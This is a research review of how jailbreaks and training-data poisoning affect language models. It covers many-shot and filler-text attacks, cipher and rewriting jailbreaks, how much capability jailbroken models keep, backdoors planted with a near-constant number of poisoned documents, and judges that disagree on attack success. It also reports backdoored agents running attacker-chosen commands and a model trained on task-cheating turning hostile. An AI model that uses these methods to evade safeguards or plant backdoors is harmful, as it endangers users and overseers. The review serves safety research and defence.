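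On Claude 2.0, five shots had no effect, but 256 worked consistently on several kinds of harmful request. The share of harmful responses was still rising when prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens. Anil and colleagues used a classifier that detects refusals, so these figures measure how often the model complied, not how useful its answers were.

"Many-shot Jailbreaking" also compared Claude 2.0 with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, and found that about 128 shots were enough for all five to adopt the bad behaviour. The comparison used yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy. It is much easier to get a model to agree with an unpleasant statement than to write instructions for a weapon, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the result for Claude alone.

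The central claim in the abstract is that "the effectiveness of this attack follows a power law, up to hundreds of shots". It concerns the probability that the model assigns to a harmful response. Anil and colleagues took the negative logarithm of this probability, which is lower when the response is more likely, and averaged it over many requests. With n shots, the average followed this curve:

average negative log-probability = C × n^(−α) + K

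C sets the starting level, α sets how quickly the value falls as shots are added, and K is the floor. For a single request with K = 0 and α = 0.5, the value halves each time the attacker quadruples the number of shots. A value of 4 with 8 shots becomes 2 with 32 shots and 1 with 128, which correspond to probabilities of about 2%, 14% and 37%. A smooth curve in the logarithm can therefore look like a sudden jump in the success rate, and a developer who tests with only a few shots could miss the danger.

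The formula has a weakness as a measure of jailbreaking because it tracks the probability of particular response texts. That probability is nearly the same as the chance of success when the answer is one word. But when the answer is long, the examples may also teach the model the style of the expected text, which would lower the formula's value even if the model were no more willing to help. The separate counts of harmful responses are therefore important.

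Anil and colleagues used the curve to judge defences. Ordinary safety training raised C but did not reduce α, and neither did training on prompts that contained the attack itself. With K = 0, the number of shots needed to bring the value down to some level L is:

n = (C / L)^(1/α)

If α is 0.5, doubling C forces the attacker to use four times as many shots. That may be enough to stop the attack when a model can read only a limited amount of text, but the attack eventually works if the context is long enough. Placing warnings before and after the prompt was simpler and worked better. With a 205-shot prompt, the warnings cut the attack success rate on one category of requests from 61% to 2%. The researchers had not yet measured whether the warnings made the model less useful for ordinary requests.

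Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models tended to need fewer shots, because α was larger. Ganguli and colleagues, also at Anthropic, had reported the opposite effect of model size in 2022 for models with RLHF. Anil and colleagues attribute their result to larger models often being better at in-context learning. If the attack uses the same ability that lets a model learn a useful task from examples, developers may find it hard to prevent the attack without damaging that ability.

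They put this forward as a hypothesis. Their main evidence was that, as more examples were added, performance on harmless tasks such as answering trivia questions followed the same kind of curve. That is suggestive, but two processes can follow curves of the same shape for different reasons. A test of the examples' content gave more specific support. Examples that were all about discrimination did not make Claude 2.0 comply with requests involving deception, but a varied set that covered every category except deception worked about as well as examples of deception itself. This would be expected if the model were learning a general pattern of compliance from the examples.

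Several later tests found the same trend. A separate group within the original team wrote its own code for the attack and ran it on Claude 2.0 with HarmBench's requests, where it succeeded more often than any other attack in that benchmark. *Compromesso! Italian Many-Shot Jailbreaks Undermine the Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that more shots in Italian generally produced more unsafe responses, with diminishing returns. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reproduced the power law on Llama 3.1 8B.

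### Harmless and meaningless filler

Adding shots gives the model both more examples and more text. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two effects. They sent prompts of up to 128,000 tokens to several sizes of Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5. Each prompt ended with one of 50 harmful requests, chosen because models had refused them without any filler before them. GPT-4o judged whether each response was safe, and the researchers repeated every test with the examples in five different orders.

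They built three sets of examples that each filled the whole 128,000 tokens. One had 128 long examples, one had 512 and one had 2,048 short ones. The ASR depended mainly on the total length. Using up to 16 times as many examples at the same length made little difference, except to when the ASR began to fall.

They then replaced the harmful examples with other text. Ordinary questions with harmless answers worked about as well as the harmful examples or better, and on the Llama models they were better at every length. Repeating a single harmless example also worked better than the harmful examples on the Llama models, as did meaningless placeholder text on the Llama 3.1 models. Continuous prose worked better than the harmful examples on Llama 3.1 and the 72B version of Qwen2.5, though not on every model.

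The ASR also rose and fell as prompts got longer. With the examples in question-and-answer form, it typically peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, then fell, and rose again near the maximum length. With continuous prose, the early peak came at roughly 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, though the 7B version of Qwen2.5 was vulnerable to prose only at the full 128,000 tokens. Researchers who tested only two lengths could therefore find longer prompts more dangerous, less dangerous or no different, depending on which lengths they chose.

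These results undermine part of the 2024 explanation, the idea that the attack works because the model learns *harmful* behaviour from the examples. The model can't learn that from harmless questions and answers, though it could still learn to answer whatever comes next, which would also be a kind of in-context learning. It can't learn even that from meaningless text with no questions or answers, so the success of such text is the best evidence that something other than learning from examples is involved. Kim and colleagues link the fall in ASR in the middle phase to the general difficulty models have with long inputs, but they acknowledge that they don't know the mechanism.

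Most of the experiments, however, opened with a role-play instruction that was itself a jailbreak. With a harmless instruction, the models mostly resisted until the prompt approached its maximum length. Over most of the range of prompt lengths, the filler therefore seems to have changed how well another jailbreak worked, although the abstract's statement that "even repetitive shots or random dummy text can circumvent model safety measures" could give the impression that the filler is an attack in its own right.

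Both papers could also be right about different models. Kim and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B before its developers had trained it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In that version, harmful examples raised the ASR and harmless ones did not, as the 2024 explanation predicts. In the finished model, harmful examples were less effective and harmless ones were more effective. Meta had reported training Llama 3.1 against many-shot jailbreaks. That training may have made the model more likely to refuse after a long list of harmful exchanges, but left it less protected against a long list of harmless ones. On this reading, Llama learned from harmful examples until its developers trained it not to, and its weakness to harmless examples is another gap in its safety training.

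The two teams also disagree about whether the topic of the examples matters. Anil and colleagues found that varied examples worked much better than examples from one unrelated category, while Kim and colleagues found little difference between topics. The teams used different models and took their examples from different sources. Kim and colleagues drew on public datasets, which developers may already have used in safety training, and they suggest that variety may help only if the examples are new to the model.

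The claim about demonstrations has held in a narrower form. More harmful examples made compliance more likely in the leading models of 2023 and in some later open ones, and another study has reproduced the power law in log-probability. But the ASR can fall as examples are added over part of the range, and the number of examples may hardly matter when the total length is fixed. Later papers often omit these limits. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026), for example, describes the 2024 result as showing that "attack success scales sharply with N", where N is the number of examples. This fairly summarizes what Anil and colleagues found on Claude 2.0 but does not reliably describe how other models behave.

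The in-context learning explanation is *unresolved*. It fits the original Claude results and the results from the early version of Llama, but it can't explain the effect of meaningless text on the finished Llama models. Researchers could test it further by comparing the effects of harmful, harmless and meaningless filler on the same model before and after each stage of safety training.

### Longer context without a jailbreak

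If long context weakens safeguards by itself, a model should refuse fewer harmful requests whenever it has a lot of other text to read, even if nobody is trying to trick it. This matters most for AI agents, which can accumulate very long contexts from web pages, files and the results of earlier steps.

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested four agents on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks that agents carry out with simulated tools, and on harmless tasks of the same kind. They used the easiest version of each task, with step-by-step instructions, so that failures would reflect context length rather than planning difficulty. They then added up to 200,000 tokens of filler, and in one case 800,000. The table gives the results with random tokens placed after the task description.

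| Model | Refusals of harmful tasks | Performance on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Rose from about 5% to 40% at 200,000 tokens | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Fell from about 80% to 10% at 200,000 tokens | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Fell slightly at first, then jumped near its maximum length | Fell by about 10 percentage points |
| GPT-5 | Stayed very high | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, the longest test |

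The Grok figure comes from the abstract. In the main text, Hadeliya and colleagues describe Grok's refusal rate at 200,000 tokens as half the original 80%, which would be about 40%. The rate falls in both the abstract and the main text, but the size of the drop is uncertain.

At 200,000 tokens, Grok had stopped refusing, but it could no longer complete the harmless tasks and its score on the harmful ones had collapsed. Even the larger drop in refusals would therefore not mean that it had become more useful to an attacker. The rise in GPT-4.1-nano's refusals also does not show that it had become safer, because its performance on harmless tasks had halved and the researchers suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals. At 800,000 tokens, it refused less often than at 200,000, while its performance continued to fall.

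DeepSeek-V3.1 should worry a safety team more. Its scores on harmful tasks rose as the filler grew to 50,000 tokens, possibly because it refused slightly less often, and it could still do the tasks. The change was small compared with those in the other two models, and a team that looked only for large changes in refusal rates would have missed it.

The position of the filler mattered as well as its length. At the same total length, GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast held up better on the harmful tasks when the filler came before the task description than when it came after. A likely reason is that filler placed afterwards separates the instructions from the point where the model starts to act on them. The type of text also affected GPT-4.1-nano, which coped best with passages from novels or encyclopedia articles, less well with random tokens, and worst with descriptions of other tasks. A result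 for "200,000 tokens" therefore means little unless the researchers also report what the tokens were and where they put them.

These tests had no jailbreak instruction, so they don't contradict the finding by Kim and colleagues that filler can strengthen one. The researchers also tested only four models, through two services, and extra filters on those services may have affected the refusals.

The general claim that longer contexts weaken safeguards has *failed*. As the context grew, refusals rose in one model, fell in another and stayed high in a third. Even in the study that found the strongest effect of length, the attack success rate fell before it rose. The more specific claim by Kim and colleagues, that context length is "the primary factor determining attack effectiveness", is *unresolved*. The evidence for it comes mainly from open Llama and Qwen models tested with one jailbreak instruction,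 and the agent tests did not vary the instruction or use harmful examples. To settle it, researchers would have to run the same jailbreaks with the same filler on newer models, at many lengths and in more than one position, and check whether the answers were still good enough to be harmful.

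## Two reassuring assumptions overturned in 2025 and 2026

Experiments in 2025 and 2026 showed that developers can't safely rely on two assumptions researchers had held that made attacks look less serious. One was that a jailbreak makes a model less capable, so an attacker who gets past its refusals gets poor answers. The other was that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of a model's training data to corrupt it, which gets harder as datasets grow.

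### Evidence that jailbreaks make models less capable

Many jailbreaks disguise a request, for instance by putting it in code or in a story. The model then has to work out the request as well as answer it, which may make its answer worse. This effect is hard to measure in a model with safety training, because a bad answer could result from either that training or an inability to do the task.

In their 2024 StrongREJECT study, Souly and colleagues separated the effect of 37 jailbreaks on a model's willingness to answer from their effect on its ability. They first applied the jailbreaks to harmful requests for Dolphin, a model without safety training. Dolphin was willing to answer anyway, so any difference between jailbreaks had to come from their effect on its ability. They then gave GPT-4o 171 harmless questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with the jailbreaks applied. In both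 tests, the jailbreaks that best prevented refusals in safety-trained models tended to produce the worst answers. They concluded that "jailbreaks bypassing a victim model's safety fine-tuning tend to reduce its capabilities".

They counted refusals by searching responses for keywords, which may explain part of this pattern. A jailbreak that merely confuses a model would then look good at preventing refusals and bad at preserving ability.

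Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, gave the loss its name and a cleaner measurement. It takes an expert to tell whether a jailbroken model has given good instructions for a weapon, and outsiders rarely have an unrestricted version of the model for comparison. The researchers therefore made models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They instructed or trained Llama 3.1 models to refuse questions about biology or maths, then used eight kinds of jailbreak to get answers anyway. The jailbreak tax is the share of the model's original accuracy that disappears:

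jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) ÷ original accuracy

Jailbroken accuracy covers only the questions that the model answered, so refusals don't raise the tax.

The jailbreak tax, the share of its accuracy a model loses when jailbroken, varied widely between jailbreaks. PAIR, in which a second model rewrites a request until the target complies, reduced Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on grade-school maths by up to 91%. The model normally got 93.9% of these questions right, so a 91% reduction would leave it with about 8%. Many-shot jailbreaking reduced its accuracy only a little. There was no clear link between how often a jailbreak worked and how much accuracy the model lost.

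Nikolić and colleagues also tested a model's existing safety training. They reworded maths problems to involve subjects such as bombs, which made Claude 3.5 Haiku refuse most of them. PAIR and a similar attack got answers more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%. To rule out the strange wording as the cause, they also rewrote each problem with harmless oddities such as unicorns, and kept only the problems the model could still solve that way.

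Even in 2025, there was evidence that some jailbreaks left a model's abilities almost intact. But two other results made the jailbreak tax look dependable where it did occur. It was about as high in Llama 3.1 405B as in the smaller versions, and it did not clearly rise or fall with the difficulty of the maths. Nikolić and colleagues concluded that "more capable models do not lead to a reduced jailbreak tax".

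### The tax falls as models improve

Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic found the opposite in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (May 2026). They tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models. Nineteen hide the request in a code or cipher, and the rest use methods such as role play. Most of the 28 came from experienced red-teamers rather than academic papers. The researchers applied them to harmless multiple-choice questions from five science benchmarks, mostly in biology. With and without a jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best score, because a determined attacker would also look for the best wording.

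On average, Haiku 4.5, the least capable model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy. Opus 4.6, the most capable, lost 7.7% when set to think for as long as possible. These are relative losses. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Haiku 4.5 scored 64.6% without a jailbreak and an average of 39.1% with one. The two kinds of loss are:

absolute loss = 64.6 − 39.1 = 25.5 percentage points

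relative loss = 25.5 ÷ 64.6 = 39.5%

Across all five benchmarks, jailbreaks lowered accuracy by an average of 20.4 points for Haiku 4.5 and 7.1 points for Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking. The table gives accuracy without and with a jailbreak, followed by the relative loss.

| Benchmark | Haiku 4.5 | Relative loss | Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP Bio | 82.2% → 55.1% | 33.0% | 89.9% → 87.8% | 2.3% |
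| ProtocolQA | 53.7% → 37.5% | 30.2% | 66.7% → 66.7% | 0.0% |
| VCT Text | 47.9% → 32.7% | 31.7% | 71.9% → 67.4% | 6.3% |
| CloningScenarios | 57.6% → 39.7% | 31.1% | 97.0% → 73.2% | 24.5% |
| GPQA Diamond | 64.6% → 39.1% | 39.5% | 92.4% → 87.3% | 5.5% |

Nearly two-thirds of Opus 4.6's average loss comes from CloningScenarios, a benchmark of questions about multi-step laboratory work with DNA. On the other four benchmarks, Opus 4.6's relative loss averages about 3.5%.

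The ability a jailbroken model keeps matters more to an attacker than the percentage it loses. On CloningScenarios, Opus 4.6 lost more points than Haiku 4.5, but it still scored 73.2% when jailbroken, above the 57.6% that Haiku 4.5 scored without a jailbreak. On every benchmark, jailbroken Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking also beat an unjailbroken Sonnet 4.5, a mid-range model.

The extra thinking explains only a small part of the decline. The published scores imply average relative losses of about 24% for Sonnet 4, 19% for Sonnet 4.5, 12% for Opus 4.5 and 11% for Opus 4.6 without maximum thinking.

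One reason for the decline is that better models can read more of the codes. In answers from three of the models, Zhu and colleagues found that success at decoding a question correlated strongly with performance on it (r = 0.79). Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Wei and colleagues had seen a similar gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo with Base64. If the tax comes from models' trouble understanding the jailbreak, it should shrink as they get better at understanding.

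That may also explain the disagreement with Nikolić and colleagues. The attacks with the highest tax in their study had another model rewrite the request, and a rewrite can lose a detail that the answer depends on. Even a more capable target can't recover a number that is no longer in the question. Zhu and colleagues used fixed templates and codes, which keep the whole question. Neither study tested this explanation, and in some tests Nikolić and colleagues told the rewriting model to leave the question itself unchanged. The two studies also used different model families.

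### Where the loss remains

Jailbreaks lowered scores more when questions required reasoning. Averaged over all the models, the relative loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on WMDP Bio, which mainly tests recall of facts. Zhu and colleagues estimated how much reasoning each benchmark requires by comparing the models' scores when they answered immediately with their best scores when they could reason first. Reasoning added about 25 points on GPQA Diamond and 1 point on WMDP Bio. For the more capable models, losses were generally larger on benchmarks that needed more reasoning. Zhu and colleagues call this suggestive, since there were only five benchmarks and they differed in other ways.

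Longer jailbreaks also degraded answers more. The number of tokens a jailbreak added had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the relative loss, and the link held both within ciphers and within other jailbreaks. An attacker who uses a long prompt to get past refusals may therefore get worse answers. But longer jailbreaks also tend to be more complicated, so length itself may not be the cause.

The largest losses came in a preliminary test of agents. Zhu and colleagues gave 30 open-ended biology tasks to a version of Opus 4.6 built not to refuse, and applied nine of the jailbreaks. Its average score fell by 40%, compared with 8% to 15% on multiple-choice questions. The loss ranged from 1.7% with one simple cipher to 75.6% with a jailbreak that was not a cipher.

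This doesn't show that agents are safe from capable attackers, because the researchers adapted jailbreaks designed for single questions, and an attacker could probably adapt them better. The agents also kept switching from the ciphers to plain text, where a monitor could have caught them. Nikolić and colleagues note that the 2024 study that introduced AgentHarm, the benchmark of harmful agent tasks, found by contrast little loss of ability, though it tested only one jailbreak.

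The strongest automated attack in the Anthropic study reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy at maximum thinking by only about 2%, and it got past the company's filters on 92% to 100% of test prompts, depending on the model.

Zhu and colleagues therefore advise developers not to rely on the jailbreak tax in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to release. They say a risk assessment should assume a loss of ability only if someone has tested that combination of model, jailbreak and task. Their evidence covers one company's models and harmless questions, and most of the 28 jailbreaks can't get past Anthropic's current filters, so the exact percentages are uncertain for other models and harmful tasks. The advice still mostly holds, because a single working attack that barely reduces the model's ability is enough to defeat a safety case that relies on the tax.

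The 2024 claim that jailbreaks tend to reduce capabilities now holds more narrowly. It applies to weaker models and to jailbreaks that elaborately disguise the request, and it may apply to agents. The more reassuring assumption that a jailbroken model will be much less useful to an attacker has failed for the most capable models on most of the question-answering tests.

### The share of training data an attacker needs

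The second assumption concerns data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in a model's training data. Unlike a jailbreak, which changes the input to a finished model, poisoning changes the model itself. Attackers often use it to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Some backdoors make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, which is also the aim of a jailbreak. Like the 2022 claim about model size, the assumption about poisoning implied that models become safer as they grow.

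Developers take much of their pretraining data from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier studies of pretraining had usually poisoned a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so the same percentage means far more poisoned documents. Anthropic describes this as the "existing assumption that larger models require proportionally more poisoned data". The assumption largely reflected how researchers set up their experiments, and they had not tested it at scale. Not everyone shared it. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025), a study of models that match images with text, credits Carlini and Terzis with proposing in 2022 that the quantity of poison is what matters.

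In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens of data. Each model's data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in random positions. These documents were meant to create a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish whenever a trigger appeared in its input.

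With 100 poisoned documents, the attack did not reliably work on any model. With 250, it worked at every size, even though the 13B model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the 600M one. The researchers also trained the 600M and 2B models on half and twice the usual amount of data. The backdoor still appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents, so the result doesn't depend on model size and data growing together.

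The share that an attacker needs therefore shrinks as the data grows. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens, and:

share = 420,000 ÷ total training tokens

The table applies this to the usual amount of data for each model, about 20 tokens per parameter. The last column shows how many documents of the same length would make up 0.1% of the data.

| Model | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
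|---|---|---|---|
| 600M | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2B | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 23,800 |
| 7B | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,300 |
| 13B | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 154,800 |

Anyone who assumed an attacker needs 0.1% would have overestimated the work by a factor of about 28 for the smallest model and about 600 for the largest.

Souly and colleagues tested two other behaviours. For the first, they resumed pretraining an existing 6.9B model and trained it to switch from English to German when the trigger appeared. For the second, they poisoned fine-tuning, the later and smaller stage of training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. This backdoor made Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with harmful requests. In both cases, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. For Llama, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

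Souly and colleagues tested the behaviour closest to a jailbreak only in fine-tuning. Their pretraining tests covered gibberish and a switch to German, which are easy to detect and do little harm. They also did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive a developer's normal safety training. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor.

Anthropic, which took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. It also argues that the result helps attackers less than it might seem, because the hard part is getting any chosen text into a developer's dataset. An attacker who could guarantee that one web page would be included could make that page longer.

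Later accounts have been less careful. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, states as a general fact that poisoning depends on the number of poisoned samples, without mentioning which behaviours the researchers tested. It adds that, according to the 2025 International AI Safety Report, the result undermines the intuition that larger datasets dilute the risk.

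### Retests with more complex behaviours

Two studies from autumn 2026 planted backdoors in agents, which can do more damage than a chatbot that produces gibberish. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4B model 161 times, varying the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. The backdoor made the agent take a harmful action in addition to the one the user had asked for. It never worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half of the data, and success became common at about 1,000. Adding clean examples did not protect the model. This supports the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, although the attack needed more than 250.

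Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters from scratch on text that was 0.1% poisoned. The poisoned text taught the models to run a command chosen by the attacker. Later training on clean data turned the models into agents but did not remove the backdoor. With the more effective of two triggers, the backdoor worked at least once in 32 attempts on 13.1% of prompts for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest.

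All three models were trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so this rise reflects model size, not the amount of clean data. This fits Souly and colleagues' suggestion that larger models learn more from each poisoned example, which could offset any dilution by clean data.

Hu and colleagues also trained the 4B model with less poison, using the less effective trigger. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number that had been enough to produce gibberish, the backdoor worked on only 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20.0% when poison made up 0.1% of the data. The 1.4% figure comes from a single training run. The researchers reduced both the number of poisoned documents and their share of the data, so the test can't show which matters more. But it does show that 250 documents are not always enough.

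The assumption that attackers must control a fixed percentage of the training data has *failed*. The newer claim that they need a near-constant number of documents has *held in a narrower form*. It holds for simple behaviours in models of up to 13B parameters, and fine-tuning experiments support it for some harmful behaviours. The number of documents depends on the behaviour, and nobody has published a test of the claim at the size of today's leading models.

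### When clean data makes poison stronger

In *Homeopathic Learning: Diluting poisoned fine-tuning data can strengthen its effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which adding clean data made the poisoning work. If only the number of poisoned examples mattered, the extra clean data should have made no difference.

In their main experiment, Clarke and colleagues told one copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They then trained a second copy on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German words. Earlier research had shown that a model can pick up a trait from such data if it started out identical to the model that wrote it, but the second copy never answered in German. They then added 100,000 ordinary number lists written for other users. A new model trained on the combined lists answered in German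 72.0% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it did not.

Longer training can't explain the change. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still produced no German, and using 20 times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4.0%.

Clarke and colleagues think the clean examples provide a contrast. In the poisoned data, the name Michael and the number task always appear together, so the model can't tell which of them goes with German. It tends to link German to the task, which is the more prominent feature, and the link has no effect in ordinary conversation. The clean lists show the same task without German, which leaves the name as the better explanation. A simple statistical model captures the idea:

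strength = 1 ÷ (1 + c/P + c/(a + q × N))

P is the number of poisoned examples and N the number of clean ones. q ranges from 0, when the clean data is unrelated to the poisoned task, to 1, when it covers the same task. The constants a and c represent how strongly the model resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. Clarke and colleagues use a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, the strength is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises it to 1 ÷ (1 + 0.3 + 0.015), or about 76%. If the clean examples are unrelated to the task, the strength stays at about 3%.

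The experimental results broadly matched the formula. When the researchers replaced the clean number lists with general instructions, the model no longer answered in German. The formula is still only rough, since it can't account for why enough poisoned data sometimes works without clean data.

The effect also appeared with a more worrying behaviour. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples of an assistant cheating on small tasks, all under an instruction to do whatever passes the grading. After this training, the model gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under that instruction, up from 4.3% before. When they replaced 80% of the examples with honest ones under a normal instruction, the rate under the grading instruction rose to 15.7%. Under the normal instruction it stayed at 4.5%, so a test without the grading instruction would have missed the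 problem.

These experiments used small models, and all the language-model tests involved fine-tuning. Clean data can weaken poisoned data in some cases. Clarke and colleagues cite a study in which poisoning less than about 5% of the human feedback data failed to create a general backdoor. But dilution has failed as a general defence. A developer who trains a test model only on a suspicious dataset could find nothing wrong, then create a backdoor by mixing that dataset with clean examples of the same task.

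## Why the early results looked stronger than they were

Many of the claims in the earlier sections failed or turned out to be narrower than people thought. The best available evidence suggests that this happened more often because people generalized too far from the results than because the experiments were careless. When researchers rebuild published jailbreaks and run them in the original settings, they usually get success rates similar to those first reported.

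### The published numbers mostly reproduce

The evidence comes from *Jailbreak Foundry*, a system in which AI agents read a jailbreak paper, write code for the attack and check the code against the paper. Its developers rebuilt 30 attacks, 22 of them with access to the original code. They tested each attack on the dataset and target model from its paper, and used the same judge where they could. On average, the rebuilt attacks had an attack success rate (ASR) 0.26 percentage points higher than the published one.

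High and low results cancel out in that average, so the typical size of the gap is more informative. That gap was 5.7 points, though recalculating it from the rates in the paper's table gives 5.9. Results for 18 of the 30 attacks were within 5 points of the original figure. Four were more than 10 points too high, and two were more than 10 points too low.

The sample leaves out some of the attacks that matter most here, including those that need a full copy of the target model, such as GCG. The developers considered only papers that reported results on AdvBench or the similar JailbreakBench, and they matched one result per paper, usually the one for the newest GPT model.

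The developers also checked low results more closely than high ones. If an attack scored more than 10 points below its original rate, another AI agent looked for mistakes and revised the code, and the developers kept the revision only if it did at least as well. High results didn't get this check, including one that beat the original by 20 points. Based on the published figures, the average would have been roughly 1.5 to 2 points below the original rates without these repairs. That gap is small, so the repairs can't explain the overall agreement.

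Some attacks succeeded much more often when they were rebuilt with the original code. The developers rebuilt five attacks with and without it. The average attack success rate was 66.5% from the paper alone and 86.3% with the code, compared with 77.0% in the original papers. One complicated attack's success rate was 48.6 points lower without the code.

A replication in the same setting also repeats any flaw in the original design. If the original judge counted empty answers as successes, or the researchers gave their own attack more attempts than its rivals, the replication will do the same. It can therefore match the original number almost exactly even if the conclusion drawn from that number is wrong.

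### Judges that change the ranking

In their 2024 StrongREJECT study, Souly and colleagues made the general charge that jailbreak papers exaggerate how well their attacks work, because common ways of judging give credit to answers that would not help anyone. Nguyen and colleagues later showed that the choice of judge can also change which attack looks best. Translation into rare languages, which fell from first of eight attacks to last, was not the only one to move, as these averages over three small models show:

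| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier trained on human preferences | Qwen3 30B with StrongREJECT's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 62.0% (7th) | 6.7% (joint 5th) | 52.7% (1st) |
| PAIR | 91.3% (2nd) | 46.0% (2nd) | 20.7% (6th) |
| DeepInception, a story within a story | 66.0% (joint 4th) | 0.0% (8th) | 37.3% (2nd) |

The three judges can't be put in order from lenient to strict. The classifier gave translation a far higher score than Qwen3 did, but found no successes for DeepInception. Persuasion's first place is also doubtful, because the same Qwen3 model wrote the persuasive prompts and judged the answers.

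Keyword matching tends to overstate how often attacks succeed, but some other judges understate it. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared eight judges on the same 1,040 responses from two Llama models under the GCG attack. One of the researchers labelled every response by hand and found 48 successes. Keyword matching missed 7 of these and wrongly added 27, so it overstated the total by about 40%. HarmBench's classifier missed 21 and wrongly added 6, so it understated the total by about 30%.

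Two of the judges ranked the two models in opposite order. HarmBench's classifier found more successes against Llama 2 (4.4%) than against Llama 3 (1.9%), while OpenAI's moderation tool found more against Llama 3 (7.7%) than against Llama 2 (3.5%). The hand labels showed little difference, at 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3. The classifier had missed a number of fake news stories and fake reviews from Llama 3, and the moderation tool had flagged many of Llama 3's refusals, mostly refusals to help make bombs or other weapons. These differences are small, and the hand labels reflect one person's view of harm, but a paper that used only one of these two judges could have reported either model as the safer one, depending on which judge it used.

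False alarms inflate a measured jailbreak success rate most when real successes are rare. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) scored a large set of responses with two judges. The first flagged 4.4% as unsafe and the second 0.3%. In a blind manual check of 500 responses from one of the models, 14% of the responses flagged by the first judge were really harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by the second.

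### Unequal numbers of attempts

In a follow-up test on Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues compared DeepInception with a method that repeatedly rewrites the request, using the Qwen3 judge throughout. They showed that changing how many attempts each attack gets, and how it arranges them, can change which attack performs better.

| | DeepInception | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Original settings | 32% (one answer) | 64% (five searches, up to 25 answers) |
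| Revised settings | 66% (five answers) | 16% (one search, up to five answers) |

Rewriting led by 32 points in the first comparison and trailed by 50 in the second. The change in the number of answers can't explain the whole reversal, because the researchers also cut the number of separate searches from five to one, and a single search can get stuck on a poor line of rewording. They ran each setting once, on 50 requests. Still, a paper could have presented either method as clearly better without misreporting any results.

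DeepInception's improvement also shows why the formula for independent tries isn't enough to correct for the number of attempts. If each try had a 32% chance of success on every request, about 85% of requests would succeed within five tries, but the measured figure was 66%. Some requests were evidently much harder than others, so extra tries helped less than the formula predicts.

When the same team sent each plain request to Llama 2 7B 100 times, the ASR reached 50% under the Qwen3 judge, 80% under the classifier and 100% under keyword matching. It was 0% under all three when the model answered each request only once. The best of the eight attacks reached 30% on this model under the Qwen3 judge. This does not show that the attacks work less well than repetition, because they had only one to 25 answers per request.

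### Extrapolating from a few tries to many

If success depends on the number of tries, a developer would like to predict what happens after 10,000 of them from a test with 100. Hughes and colleagues offered a way to do this in 2024 with Best-of-N jailbreaking, which makes many random variations of a request and tries them all. They reported that its success followed a power law. In the form that Biroli tests, the share of requests that remain unbroken after N variations is:

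unbroken share ≈ c × N^(−ν)

If the exponent ν is constant, every doubling of the number of variations, N, reduces the share of unbroken requests by the same factor. Biroli tested this on five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and found that ν was not constant. In one long run, it rose from about 0.1 at two variations to more than 2 after several hundred. Doubling N leaves 93% of the remaining requests unbroken when ν is 0.1, but only 25% when ν is 2.

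The explanation lies in how much requests differ. If p is the chance that one variation of a given request succeeds, then:

unbroken share = average of (1 − p)^N over all requests

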